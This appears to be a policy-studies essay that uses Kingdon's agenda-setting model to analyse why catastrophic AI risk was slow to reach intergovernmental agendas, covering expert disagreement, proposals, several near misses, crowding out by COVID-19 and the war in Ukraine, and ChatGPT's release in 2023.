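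AI specialists were divided over catastrophic risk, according to Baum (2016). Some wanted immediate action because the possible catastrophe was so large, even if the machines that might cause it were decades or centuries away. Others thought the fear speculative and premature. The White House could have seen this split in the 161 responses to its request for comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on the risk, collected extracts in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Stephen Smith, responding for the main American scientific society for AI, wrote that most researchers were sceptical of "superintelligent AI", a system far beyond human ability. The Association for Computing Machinery's AI group thought such a system was decades away and might never arrive. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wanted doomsday scenarios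 kept to science fiction and debating clubs.

MIRI chose these extracts, so they don't show how common each view was, but they suggest that the disagreement was narrower than it looked. The scientific society that doubted superintelligence also said that research on making AI safer and more robust was urgent, and it wanted a discipline of AI safety engineering. It saw losing control of AI as no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. Sceptics and those who were worried could therefore agree on laboratory research, but officials who asked whether humanity was in danger got contradictory answers.

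Perry and Uuk, citing another paper by Baum, add that some of the scepticism seemed to come from companies protecting their interests, much as tobacco firms had disputed the link between smoking and cancer. Motives are hard to establish, and sincere doubt would have had the same effect on officials. An issue can still rise on the policy agenda when experts disagree, as climate-induced migration did with help from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. AI had no comparable body to tell governments what experts jointly believed.

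### Proposals that gave diplomats little to do

Specialists had been making proposals since at least 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy called for a complete halt to research on General AI. Perry and Uuk survey the later proposals. Some writers wanted national regulators, and others wanted the United States to speed up work on a friendly version of the technology before anyone built a dangerous one. A 2013 paper proposed a treaty. Several writers suggested worldwide surveillance to detect rogue projects, and one proposed giving that job to a limited AI. In 2018 Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an international forum for discussing AI and setting non-binding standards, though they did not have General AI in mind.

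Perry and Uuk complained that researchers had worked on what ought to happen and neglected how a government would come to do it. Their example is the surveillance proposal, which a legislature would have to pass and an agency would have to run, and whose purpose might drift over the years. They expected most ideas in the field to fail Kingdon's tests for similar reasons, and thought that an easier or less politically difficult option would usually win. Their essay has no data of its own, and much of it consists of questions for other researchers, but Kingdon's tests do separate the proposals fairly clearly.

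A treaty restricting AI research, or a halt to it, did badly on Kingdon's criteria for a viable policy proposal. Technical feasibility was doubtful because nobody had shown how an inspector would tell forbidden research from permitted research. Value acceptability was worse, since governments wanted more AI research and most of the scientists doing it saw no need to stop. On cost, a country could have lost growth and military advantage, with no assurance that its rivals would accept the same limits.

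Ethics principles did much better, because they committed nobody to much. In January 2017 AI researchers and others at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles, one of which was to plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. A government could endorse this principle without changing anything it did. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) was similarly general. It listed "policy desiderata", considerations that policymakers should weigh more heavily if superintelligence were coming. The list was useful groundwork, but a minister could not have tabled it at a summit.

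Research was the proposal closest to ready. In his 2016 submission to the White House, Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread the concern, offered four "shovel ready" topics: how to supervise a system when feedback on its behaviour is scarce, how to build one that does not resist interruption, how to stop it meeting its goals in destructively literal ways, and how it could learn what people value. All four were feasible, and mainstream researchers at Google and OpenAI were interested in closely related problems. They were also cheap. Perry and Uuk cite estimates that put world spending on AI risk at $9 million to $20 million.

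However, a government can fund research by itself, so the proposal that best passed Kingdon's tests needed no diplomacy. This helps explain why the subject could make some progress in laboratories and funding agencies while staying off intergovernmental agendas.

The Finnish-backed project is the clearest evidence of this, because its purpose was to find things for diplomats to do. Its researchers gathered 107 ideas for reducing existential risk, mainly from their own brainstorming and workshops with other specialists. They scored each idea for difficulty, value and the resources already going to it, and cut the list to 17, then six, then three. The final three were rules for research on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, international exercises for engineered pandemics, and efforts to build attention to existential risk in general. The report has a section on AI as a danger, but none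 of its 17 shortlisted ideas was specific to AI. Several concerned pandemics or dangerous pathogens, where proposals could build on existing institutions such as the World Health Organization and the Biological Weapons Convention.

This is limited evidence, because a different group might have scored the ideas differently, and the researchers dropped some for reasons unrelated to merit. Still, the researchers took the risk from AI seriously, and a foreign ministry listened to them. If they could not come up with an AI proposal worth recommending to diplomats, foreign ministries were unlikely to be discussing a better one.

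Researchers at the Global Priorities Project also knew that they were early. They reported that most international decision-makers were not particularly aware of existential risk. Their third recommendation was for training courses, further reports, a General Assembly resolution and perhaps a UN office, which amounted to what Kingdon called softening up. They had just taught a session to students at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. To show how long such work takes, they cited a protocol banning blinding laser weapons, which came into force twelve years after a government first raised the issue. Experts had recognised a serious risk from climate change in the 1950s, but governments did not set up their scientific panel on it until 1988.

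### Growth, rivalry and no constituency

Officials had a settled view that AI was mainly for innovation. Schiff found that innovation was the most-mentioned theme in 40 of his 63 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four, although nearly as many documents discussed ethics (57) as innovation (59). The most common policy "problem" was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits. Officials often valued ethics as a way to secure those benefits, since people are more willing to buy a technology they trust.

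This left few groups likely to argue for caution. Perry and Uuk borrow a distinction between policies with "publics", meaning groups with more than a passing interest in the subject, and policies without them. They thought AI risk was unlikely to attract a public because the problem seemed remote, costly and abstract. Farmers will lobby about drought and truckers about fuel prices, but the people with most to lose from human extinction include those not yet born, who have no vote. The project for Finland's foreign ministry made the same point about existential risks in general. It also noted that a country bears the whole cost of reducing such a risk while the rest of the world gets most of the benefit, so each government has a reason to leave the work to others.

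Individual leaders had little to gain either. In 2016 Barack Obama told an interviewer from *Wired* that general AI was still a reasonably long way off and that he had asked his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He did see "some prudence" in having benchmarks that would show it coming. If it took three decades or five, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to see it and work out what to do. That position was reasonable given his forecast, but it left the work to a successor. Boris Johnson went further in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2019, asking whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators" sent to cull the human race. But this was one line in a speech about technology in general, and he proposed nothing to address the danger.

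Herweg and colleagues' test for the politics stream is whether a well-placed politician is willing to champion a proposal, and it is hard to name one who was before 2023. The change of American president in January 2017 made such a champion less likely in the United States, the country that mattered most. In 2019, Perry and Uuk advised against trying to persuade a nationalistic administration to support more UN involvement, and thought bilateral cooperation on accidents was more promising.

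The evidence on politics is weaker than that on the other two streams, because no proposal got far enough for a leader to reject it. The emphasis on growth may not have been a separate obstacle, since officials who saw no danger had no reason to write about one, and politicians could hardly promote a solution that specialists had not produced. Mucciaroni's doubts about the streams' independence apply here, because an accepted warning sign would probably have changed both the proposals and the politics.

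### Five near misses

The table lists five occasions when something close to catastrophic AI risk reached officials, and what was presented to them each time. Looking at these cases helps avoid reasoning backwards from the outcome.

| Occasion | Problem | Solution | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN side event, 2015 | Described to diplomats, then recast as terrorism | Raising awareness | One small sponsor with another priority |
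| Autonomous weapons talks, from 2014 | A narrower one: weapons and the law of war | A treaty, among other options | Governments divided |
| White House report, 2016 | Described, then set aside | Research | A president about to leave office |
| OECD principles, 2019 | A different one: public trust | Non-binding principles | Favourable |
| UK strategy, 2021 | Acknowledged | Little for other governments to join | Growth came first |

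On 7 October 2015 diplomats at UN headquarters in New York heard about human extinction. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford recorded the speakers as Bostrom, its director, and Max Tegmark, a physicist from the Future of Life Institute. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) quotes Bostrom as saying that "all the really big existential risks" came from human activity. He said most of the plausible ones involved technologies that people expected but had not yet built.

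Georgia's mission to the UN had organised the event with UNICRI, a UN research institute on crime and justice. Its main subject was national plans for handling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Georgia was the first country to adopt such a plan with the institute's help and wanted to share its experience. UNICRI's own account, *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), reports 130 participants from more than 65 countries, a good turnout for a side event. It gives the AI briefing one paragraph, which is mostly about misuse by terrorists, who might want autonomous systems to deliver dangerous materials. The words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear.

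The follow-up stayed within that setting. In late November, the institute briefed delegates on the sidelines of the annual chemical weapons conference in The Hague, according to UNICRI's *Emerging Technologies and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015). UNICRI (2016) also lists a December meeting with a group of governments interested in the same materials. The institute's AI programme, which had put Bostrom in front of diplomats, then grew into a permanent centre in The Hague with a special focus on crime and terrorism. A standing body is the strongest sign of attention on the previous section's scale, but this one worked on the problem its parent institute already worked on.

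All three streams were weak at the event itself. Diplomats heard a description of the danger, but they had nothing to decide, and no decisions can be made at a side event. The sponsor had a different aim. The speakers got a hearing by joining a meeting about weapons materials, and it is hard to see how else they could have got one in 2015. As a result, the organisers fitted AI into their own subject.

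The talks on autonomous weapons went much further. Governments began them in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In December 2016, states agreed to create a formal group of governmental experts, open to all members, according to the Dutch peace organisation PAX (2019). By March 2019, delegates had held seven meetings, four of them in the formal group (ICT4Peace, 2019). UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent the March 2019 meeting a message calling for a ban on machines that could take lives without human involvement.

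So these talks had a place on the calendar, a campaign behind them, a concrete proposal, the support of the UN Secretary-General and a vivid image. Perry and Uuk note that warnings about "armed quadcopters" had drawn little press attention until campaigners renamed the weapons "slaughterbots" and released a short film.

The subject, however, was the conduct of war. The Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* summarises the guiding principles that the group adopted, under which humanitarian law applies to all weapons systems and people must keep responsibility for decisions to use them. Delegates meant that a commander must answer for an attack, though the principle can sound like one about losing control of AI. A weapon could satisfy all the principles even if its designers were working towards a system that nobody could restrain.

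The talks on lethal autonomous weapons might have served as a first step towards addressing catastrophic risk. Perry and Uuk suggest that work on nearer problems could earn advocates the contacts and standing they would need for the larger one, and some of the same people and organisations campaigned on both. But the talks stalled. In 2021 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) held three sessions and considered a binding treaty, a political declaration, a clearer statement of existing law and no further measures. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that delegates could not agree even on how to record their discussions. Because the forum works by consensus, a few objectors were enough to block agreement. This case suggests that a better-prepared proposal on catastrophic risk could also have failed for political reasons alone.

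The White House came closest to addressing catastrophic AI risk. In October 2016, a report by one of its councils described a scenario in which machines improve themselves until humans are "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst" (quoted by MIRI). The committee responsible concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: address present risks to security, privacy and safety, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

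This argument hurts an issue's prospects because, if the right policies are the same whether or not the danger is real, nobody has to decide whether it is, and the issue needs no place of its own on the agenda. The committee had identified a problem and had a solution available, but it attached the solution to other problems. The argument also depended on the forecast in the covering letter, where the president's science adviser and chief technology officer called human-level machines "very unlikely" within twenty years. If they had expected such machines within five, the right policies might have differed depending on whether the danger was real.

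MIRI welcomed the report as "very promising" because the council took the discussion seriously and backed long-term research. In Kingdon's terms, this was progress in softening up, and officials did become more familiar with the subject. But the council published the report less than four weeks before the election that Donald Trump won, and the people who had run the workshops soon left the White House. In 2019 Trump signed an executive order titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

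That same year, governments coupled the three streams around a different problem, which was that a wary public might not use AI. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles on AI that 42 countries backed, including the United States. Under the principles, AI systems should respect human rights, be explainable, and be robust, secure and safe. In a passage that Schiff quotes, the OECD called trustworthiness "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI". The principles addressed the problem of public trust, were not legally binding, and placed almost no burden on governments. They also suited governments that wanted growth. G20 leaders endorsed a version a month later and gave similar reasons.

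The OECD principles include safety, but in the ordinary sense that a product should work properly and not pose an unreasonable hazard. They don't mention extinction or loss of human control. The agreement shows that by 2019 governments, including an American administration sceptical of international bodies, could act together on AI when the problem was one they already had. Distrust of joint action therefore can't fully explain why they didn't address catastrophic risk.

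The last near miss came in September 2021, when the British government stated in a single sentence of its National AI Strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning one whose goals differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. Unlike the White House five years earlier, it did not go on to explain why the risk should make little difference. To people who had spent years briefing officials, the sentence was evidence that the idea had become respectable inside a major government.

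But it was a passing mention in a ten-year national plan to make Britain an AI superpower. Most of the plan concerned skills, investment, data and business-friendly regulation. Ministers did not campaign on the sentence, and in the second year of the pandemic they had other issues to address with voters. A minister who wanted to act on it abroad would have found research to fund and principles to sign, but very little that a group of governments could adopt together.

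## Did COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine crowd out AI risk?

Britain published its sentence on long-term AI risk during the pandemic, and Russia invaded Ukraine five months later. Perhaps COVID-19, from early 2020, and the war, from February 2022, took up so much of governments' limited attention that catastrophic AI risk stayed off agendas it would otherwise have reached.

The last part of that claim is the hardest to establish. Ministers clearly spent 2020 on hospitals and much of 2022 on weapons and gas supplies. But these crises crowded out AI risk only if the issue was already rising and would have reached the agenda in calmer years. Climate change is a better candidate for having been crowded out, because governments already had a green agenda. The Global Challenges Foundation, in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2022), complained that this agenda "continues to be shelved and deprioritised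 in response to other crises".

### How one problem displaces another

*The rise and fall of social problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988), the classic sociological account of limited attention, describes how problems compete for public attention in the media and other public arenas. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, because a newspaper has only so many pages and a parliamentary committee only so many sitting days. Attention in one arena also brings attention in others. A problem that fills the news is more likely to get a hearing in parliament, and the hearing then makes more news. Problems need continuing drama to keep their place in these arenas.

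Problems compete for attention on very unequal terms. Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*, summarise Hilgartner and Bosk's ranking. A few problems have celebrity status, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay on the margins. Catastrophic AI risk was on the margins in 2020. A problem there has almost no attention to lose, so a crisis can at most stop it from gaining more. Crowding out is therefore harder to detect for AI risk than for climate change, because there is no fall in attention to measure.

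Attention is scarcest at the top of government. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont (2025), in *Policymaking in times of crisis*, argue that leaders leave most issues to lower-level officials because a few urgent ones take up all their time. A crisis should therefore draw ministers away from an issue before it draws away specialists. It may not change the formal agenda much. The paper describes a study by Spaitzman and Gilad of more than 21 years of Israeli cabinet meetings. Prime ministers rarely made last-minute changes to the agenda during three national crises, because the coalition parties had negotiated it. Diplomats also negotiate their agendas in advance, so a crisis may do more harm to issues that are not yet on the agenda than to those that are.

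The UN's September 2020 session roughly illustrates how capacity limits an agenda. Digital Watch's *Digital on the agenda of the UN General Assembly's 75th session* (2020) counts the leaders' recorded statements that mentioned digital technology. In three-minute statements for the UN's 75th anniversary, 17 of 113 countries mentioned it (15%), compared with 76 of 176 (43%) in the longer annual speeches. Speakers with less time probably drop lesser subjects first, but the occasions also differed, so length may not explain the whole gap.

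### Did the pandemic displace climate change?

The best evidence on displacement is about climate change. Much of it comes from tests of the "finite pool of worry", the hypothesis that people have limited emotional resources, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others.

*COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022) compared daily COVID-19 cases and deaths with tweets about climate change. The data covered nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021 (Stony Brook Medicine, 2022). When cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about the climate, and with less fear and anger. A later study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025), reports that this association was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State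 and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans' sharing of climate change links on Facebook fell by 80% in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires and droughts, then dropped again.

However, people who post less about a threat may be just as worried about it. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) combined surveys with Twitter and news data from the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents saw it as a bigger threat than COVID-19. Surveys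 are the better guide to worry, since the people still tweeting about the climate during a wave of deaths may not have been typical.

There is less evidence about the war. *How is political trust associated with economic and environmental policy prioritization?* reports that people in Finland and across Europe gave the environment notably lower priority between 2019 and 2023, particularly during the first wave of COVID-19 and after the invasion. Inflation and energy prices were also rising, and the study was not designed to establish the cause.

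These studies all measure the public. Governments could behave differently, because ministers have limited time whatever voters feel. *What has happened and what has not happened* (Knill and Steinebach, 2022) examines the 375 policy proposals that the German parliament received between January 2020 and February 2021. It compares each policy area's share of the total with its average share for 2016 to 2019. Domestic commerce's share rose 252% as the government tried to protect businesses. Immigration lost 70% of its share, technology 26% and the environment 24%. Areas did better if their advocates could tie proposals to the pandemic.

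The figure for technology is only weak support for the crowding-out claim. Technology was one of five areas that had taken an unusually large share before the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. Only five of the 20 areas changed by more than they normally do. The measure also has gaps. Health gained no share during the pandemic, mainly because the government handled the pandemic by executive order.

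Some issues gained from the crisis because advocates could connect them to it. *The 2021 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2021) found that the media, scientists, governments and companies linked health and climate change more in 2020 than ever before, and named COVID-19 as a major driver. *The 2022 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2022) found another record in 2021. Crises therefore seem to crowd out some issues in governments but not others, and how much an issue loses depends partly on whether somebody can present it as part of the emergency.

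### What happened to AI

If the crises crowded out AI risk, governments should have raised it less between 2020 and 2022 and more once the crises eased. Other new issues unrelated to the crises should have lost a similar amount of attention, since the shortage was general.

Speeches in the UN's General Debate offer a partial test, because leaders or their ministers can raise any topic there each September. Digital Watch has counted the speeches that mention digital policy, a category that includes AI, cybersecurity and internet access. The table combines its 2020 report with *UNGA 77 in brief* (2022) and *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023).

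| Year | Speeches raising digital issues | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 47 | Before the pandemic |
| 2018 | 63 | Before the pandemic |
| 2019 | 84 | Before the pandemic |
| 2020 | 76 | First year of the pandemic |
| 2022 | 92 | Seven months after the invasion |
| 2023 | 94, with AI in 39 | War continuing, ten months after ChatGPT's release |

The number of speeches mentioning digital issues fell only slightly in 2020, but the earlier trend is a fairer comparison than the 2019 count. The count had been rising by about 18 a year, so without the pandemic it might have reached 102, about 26 more than it did. There is no comparable total for 2021, but Digital Watch's observers wrote in *76th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 76)* (2021) that digital issues seemed to be losing ground to climate change, COVID-19 and geopolitical crises. By 2022 the count had passed its 2019 level,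 despite the war in Ukraine and the accompanying food and energy crises. For digital issues in general, then, crowding out seems to have been real but brief, and due more to the pandemic than to the war.

The change from 2022 to 2023 is harder to reconcile with the claim. The total hardly changed, but Digital Watch reported a "sharp rise" in speeches about AI and attributed it mainly to the launch of ChatGPT. If leaders had been putting off new technology issues until they had time for them, the whole category should have grown. It looks more like leaders who already talked about technology switched to AI.

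The crises had not eased much either. The pandemic had receded, but the war in Ukraine still dominated Eastern European leaders' speeches at the UN that September, according to the World Economic Forum (2023). Governments met at Bletchley less than four weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the start of the war in Gaza. Even so, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) counted 2,175 mentions of AI in legislatures around the world in 2023, up from 1,247 the year before. Just Security reported that wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan dominated the UN's high-level week in 2024, but that AI was still a key topic. AI might have received even more attention without the wars, but they clearly did not crowd it out.

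Knill and Steinebach's study of four earlier economic crises in Germany casts doubt on the idea of a recovery. Policy areas that had lost attention did not generally win it back. Energy and the environment were exceptions because advocates could use a new shock, the Fukushima nuclear accident for energy and dying forests for the environment. If AI followed the same pattern, the end of another crisis would not have been enough to bring about its rise in 2023 without a new shock.

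Diplomats and officials kept working on AI through both crises. In June 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, fifteen founding members launched the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that supports research on responsible uses of AI. France cited the partnership in its UN speech that September, according to Digital Watch. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject. In November 2021 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. The president of the UN General Assembly praised UNESCO for completing the two-year process. Guterres had also created a technology envoy's office. Its acting head listed AI among the main digital challenges in *Remarks at International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2021* (2021).

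National politicians in some countries kept talking about AI too. AI Index (2021) shows that mentions of AI rose in the US Congress and the UK Parliament in 2020 but fell in Canada's Parliament.

A defender of the crowding-out claim could reasonably reply that much of this work had begun before the pandemic, and that specialists could continue it while their ministers were busy elsewhere. This fits what Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont say about leaders, and it might have been much harder to get a new item onto the agenda. But catastrophic risk did not need a new forum. Advocates could have pressed for a paragraph in one of the texts governments were already drafting, as humanitarian organisations had done for migration at Cancún. These texts dealt with rights, ethics and ordinary safety, much as the OECD's principles had in 2019.

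The issue had also been almost absent from diplomacy before the pandemic and the war, when governments had time for it. Guterres recalled in 2023 that when he raised AI in his 2017 speech, only two other leaders mentioned it (*UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*). Those mentions came more than two years before COVID-19, and they concerned AI of any kind. *Digital policy on the agenda of the UN General Assembly's 74th session* (Digital Watch, 2019) found that speakers who brought up technology talked mostly about development and cybersecurity, usually in general terms.

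### The pandemic as an argument for preparing

But the pandemic also made extreme risks easier to discuss. A disaster that specialists had warned about for years had just disrupted most of the world's economies, so warnings about another unlikely disaster sounded less far-fetched.

The clearest example is "Our Common Agenda", which Guterres published in September 2021. *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* (finm and ab, 2021) describes it in detail on a forum for effective altruists, a movement that had long worried about AI. According to this summary, Guterres argued that the pandemic should make international institutions ready for "potentially more extreme, or even existential, threats". He wanted a report on global risks every five years and an emergency platform that would bring leaders together in any sufficiently large crisis. One of his outside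 advisers was Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had published a book on existential risk in 2020. Ord urged the UN to start addressing risks more severe than COVID-19.

This was a large change from the 97 mentions that Boyd and Wilson had found in the UN's archive, but AI had a small part in it. Guterres's examples of possible catastrophes included technology "gone awry", but he didn't name AI. He discussed AI under a proposed Global Digital Compact, which might promote regulation to keep it "aligned with shared global values". To a specialist this sounds like the alignment problem, though finm and ab thought the wording might be a coincidence.

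Governments then took from the document what suited them. In 2022, 47 of the 190 member states that spoke in the General Debate mentioned it, by Digital Watch's count, and most welcomed its support for multilateral cooperation and UN reform. In the G20, only Japan, South Africa and the EU backed it. Boris Johnson had similarly borrowed an argument familiar from writing on existential risk in his UN speech in September 2021. He told the assembly that the average mammalian species lasts about a million years and that humanity was still young. He used the argument to call for action on climate change, since Britain was about to host a climate summit.

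Specialists disagree about how much the crises increased interest in catastrophic risks. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-risk office, says that COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine spurred official interest. It cites the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed by the US Congress in 2022, which covers threats from emerging technologies along with pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. *Global existential risks*, a paper from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, attributes the interest to a few influential thinkers and organisations, though it also notes that the invasion made a large nuclear war seem more likely.

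Neither explanation comes with a test. The timing of "Our Common Agenda" was also partly due to the UN's 75th anniversary, when member states asked Guterres for the report. Still, the pandemic probably contributed to the softening up that advocates had been attempting since at least 2015, by giving officials a recent example of a global catastrophe and a reason to ask what might come next. This may have partly made up for the time and attention it took away from AI risk.

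### Cause, delay or neither?

Even a severe shortage of attention would probably not have changed the outcome by itself. In the earlier example of an imaginary country with ageing dams, all three streams are ready in one month out of 200, so the chance that they coincide at least once in three ordinary years is about 17%. If a war halved the share of months in which a minister is willing to take the matter on, that chance would fall to about 9%. The war would therefore stop the engineers from succeeding in roughly eight cases out of 100.

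AI risk was in a worse position than the dams, because officials lacked an accepted sign of danger and diplomats had no suitable proposal to adopt. Ministers with more free time would not have quickly produced either. Crowding out is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the issue stayed off intergovernmental agendas from 2020 to 2022.

The pandemic could more easily have caused a delay. Softening up depends on meetings, and the pandemic disrupted many of them. In 2021, Estonia told the UN that it regretted the pandemic's damage to its joint projects with other states on digital development. If briefings on AI risk suffered in the same way, some officials would have heard the arguments a year or so later. But a delay like this can't explain much of the 2023 timing if the trigger was ChatGPT, because its release date depended on when OpenAI was ready, not on whether ministers had time.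 Lost preparation would have had more effect on the quality of the proposals available when the window opened.

Better data could settle some of this. The UN General Debate Corpus has made speeches from 1946 onwards searchable by word, country and year. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017) introduced the corpus with 7,314 speeches up to 2014. A researcher could count references to AI, and separately to extinction or loss of control, and compare countries that the crises hit hard with countries that they largely spared. If the war crowded out AI, Poland and the Baltic states should have dropped the subject in 2022 more often than Latin American governments. Counting references to biotechnology and other new issues would provide a comparison. G7 and G20 communiqués would show whether the same thing happened in texts that governments had to agree on, and *The UN Security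 Council debates 1992-2023* (2019) covers a forum where crises take up much of the time.

Leaders hardly mentioned catastrophic AI risk before 2023, so their speeches may not be enough to show whether other crises crowded it out. The evidence would have to come from inside governments, in ministers' diaries, staff assignments and early drafts of summit agendas. A draft from 2020 or 2022 that listed the loss of control of AI, with a note that an official had removed it to make room for vaccines or Ukraine, would be stronger evidence of crowding out than any of these counts.

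## What opened the window in 2023?

The release of ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, on 30 November 2022 only partly explains why catastrophic AI risk reached intergovernmental agendas in 2023, though it is the usual explanation. ChatGPT got ministers and heads of government talking about AI, but the G7 countries' plans for AI in spring 2023 were about matters such as copyright and disinformation. The first clear sign of a leader taking up the threat to humanity's survival came in late May, when the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of three AI companies.

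| Date | Outside government | Governments and the UN |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model | |
| Late March | Open letter calls for a six-month pause | Britain publishes a white paper on regulating AI |
| Mid-April | | Twelve members of the European Parliament call for a global summit |
| 30 April | | G7 digital ministers plan talks on generative AI |
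| 1 May | News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google | |
| 4 May | | President Biden meets AI companies |
| 20 May | | G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI process |
| 24 May | | Sunak and three company heads discuss "existential threats" |
| 30 May | One-sentence statement on extinction | |
| 7 June | | Britain announces a summit on AI safety |
| 12 June | | The UN Secretary-General repeats the experts' warning |
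| 18 July | | The Security Council holds its first formal meeting on AI |

A trigger has to come before the change it is supposed to explain, and officials reacting to it would probably mention it. It also has to concern the same subject as the change. An event that made governments worry about copyright can't by itself explain why they worried about extinction.

### A popular product as a focusing event

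ChatGPT easily meets the criteria of timing and mentions. When the G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, at the end of April, The Japan Times (2023) reported that ChatGPT's debut had made rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, a pressing issue for governments. Asia News Network (2023) reported that ChatGPT dominated the meeting and that, according to someone in the room, every minister talked about AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, UN Secretary-General Guterres (2023) said that "like everyone here" he had been "shocked and impressed" by generative AI.

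The subject matches less well. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the digital ministers planned to take stock of generative AI "in the near term" and to hold talks that could cover governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. Three weeks later in Hiroshima, the leaders of the G7 (2023) wanted to take stock "immediately", and they turned the planned talks into a named process, to be held by the end of the year. But they kept practically the same list of topics, and neither list included extinction or loss of control.

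An official at the summit, quoted by the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, said that AI was "very much seizing the attention of leaders". This is good evidence that AI had reached the governmental agenda by May, but it is not evidence that catastrophic AI risk had done so.

Whether ChatGPT was a focusing event depends on how much harm a focusing event must involve. Kingdon's examples are mostly disasters, and ChatGPT was a product that millions enjoyed using. But researchers also count milder events, such as the fame of Knut the polar bear, so an event can qualify without causing harm. Schiff's study showed that American officials had long cited technical advances and competition far more often than disasters.

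The closest precedent is AlphaGo's victory in 2016, which governments mostly took as a reason to invest. ChatGPT affected them differently, perhaps because anyone with a web browser could try it and it could do so many things. Officials could see without a briefing that it might matter for schools, courts and their own offices. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister told the Security Council that only humans had written his speech.

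People could see ChatGPT as the start of an economic race, a machine for copying authors' work, or an early version of something nobody would be able to control. Chatham House, a London think tank, says of crises in general that the way people frame an incident determines whether they see an isolated failure or a larger threat that calls for an exceptional response. It seems best to call ChatGPT a focusing event for AI, since somebody still had to argue that it was a warning about catastrophe.

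### Expert testimony in place of an indicator

Officials had one striking number for how fast AI was spreading. Guterres told the Security Council that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, whereas printed books had taken more than fifty years to spread across Europe. But this number measures popularity, and it could just as easily be used to argue for investment. In the same speech, he cited an estimate that AI could add $10 trillion to $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030.

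A better indicator had been available since 2016, when researchers told the White House that one sign of approaching General AI would be a single method replacing several separate ones. GPT-4 arguably met that description, since the same model could write computer code, summarise documents and pass professional exams. Officials in 2023 seem not to have gone back to the researchers' list of signs. GPT-4 probably had more effect on specialists than on officials. Two weeks after its release, specialists published the pause letter, which called for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

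Officials cited testimony instead. On 12 June, Guterres (2023) said that the alarm bells over generative AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it" (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). Testimony can partly serve as an indicator, because a growing number of worried experts is a kind of measurement. It is also easier for a politician to use than a technical benchmark. But it gives officials nothing to track from year to year, and it depends on the experts' credibility.

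Governments also received a kind of feedback, though it concerned AI in general. *Future Shock* (Leslie and Perini, 2024) describes an international governance crisis in which public concern about the hasty release of generative AI grew while effective rules were missing. It points to weak enforcement of existing data and intellectual property laws, regulators who lacked the capacity to deal with AI, and companies that used talk of ethics to avoid real constraints. Meanwhile, a few firms controlled most of the data, computing power and skills, and competed to release products quickly. By this account, governments and others were badly prepared despite having spent years drafting principles and standards.

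This helps explain why officials felt exposed in early 2023, but it is less useful for explaining the timing of the change, because rules had lagged behind AI for years. Specialists already knew about the gap, and ChatGPT made it visible to ministers. Leslie and Perini's concerns are also much broader than catastrophe, so a government could accept their whole diagnosis and still address only copyright, privacy and market power.

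### How extinction came into it

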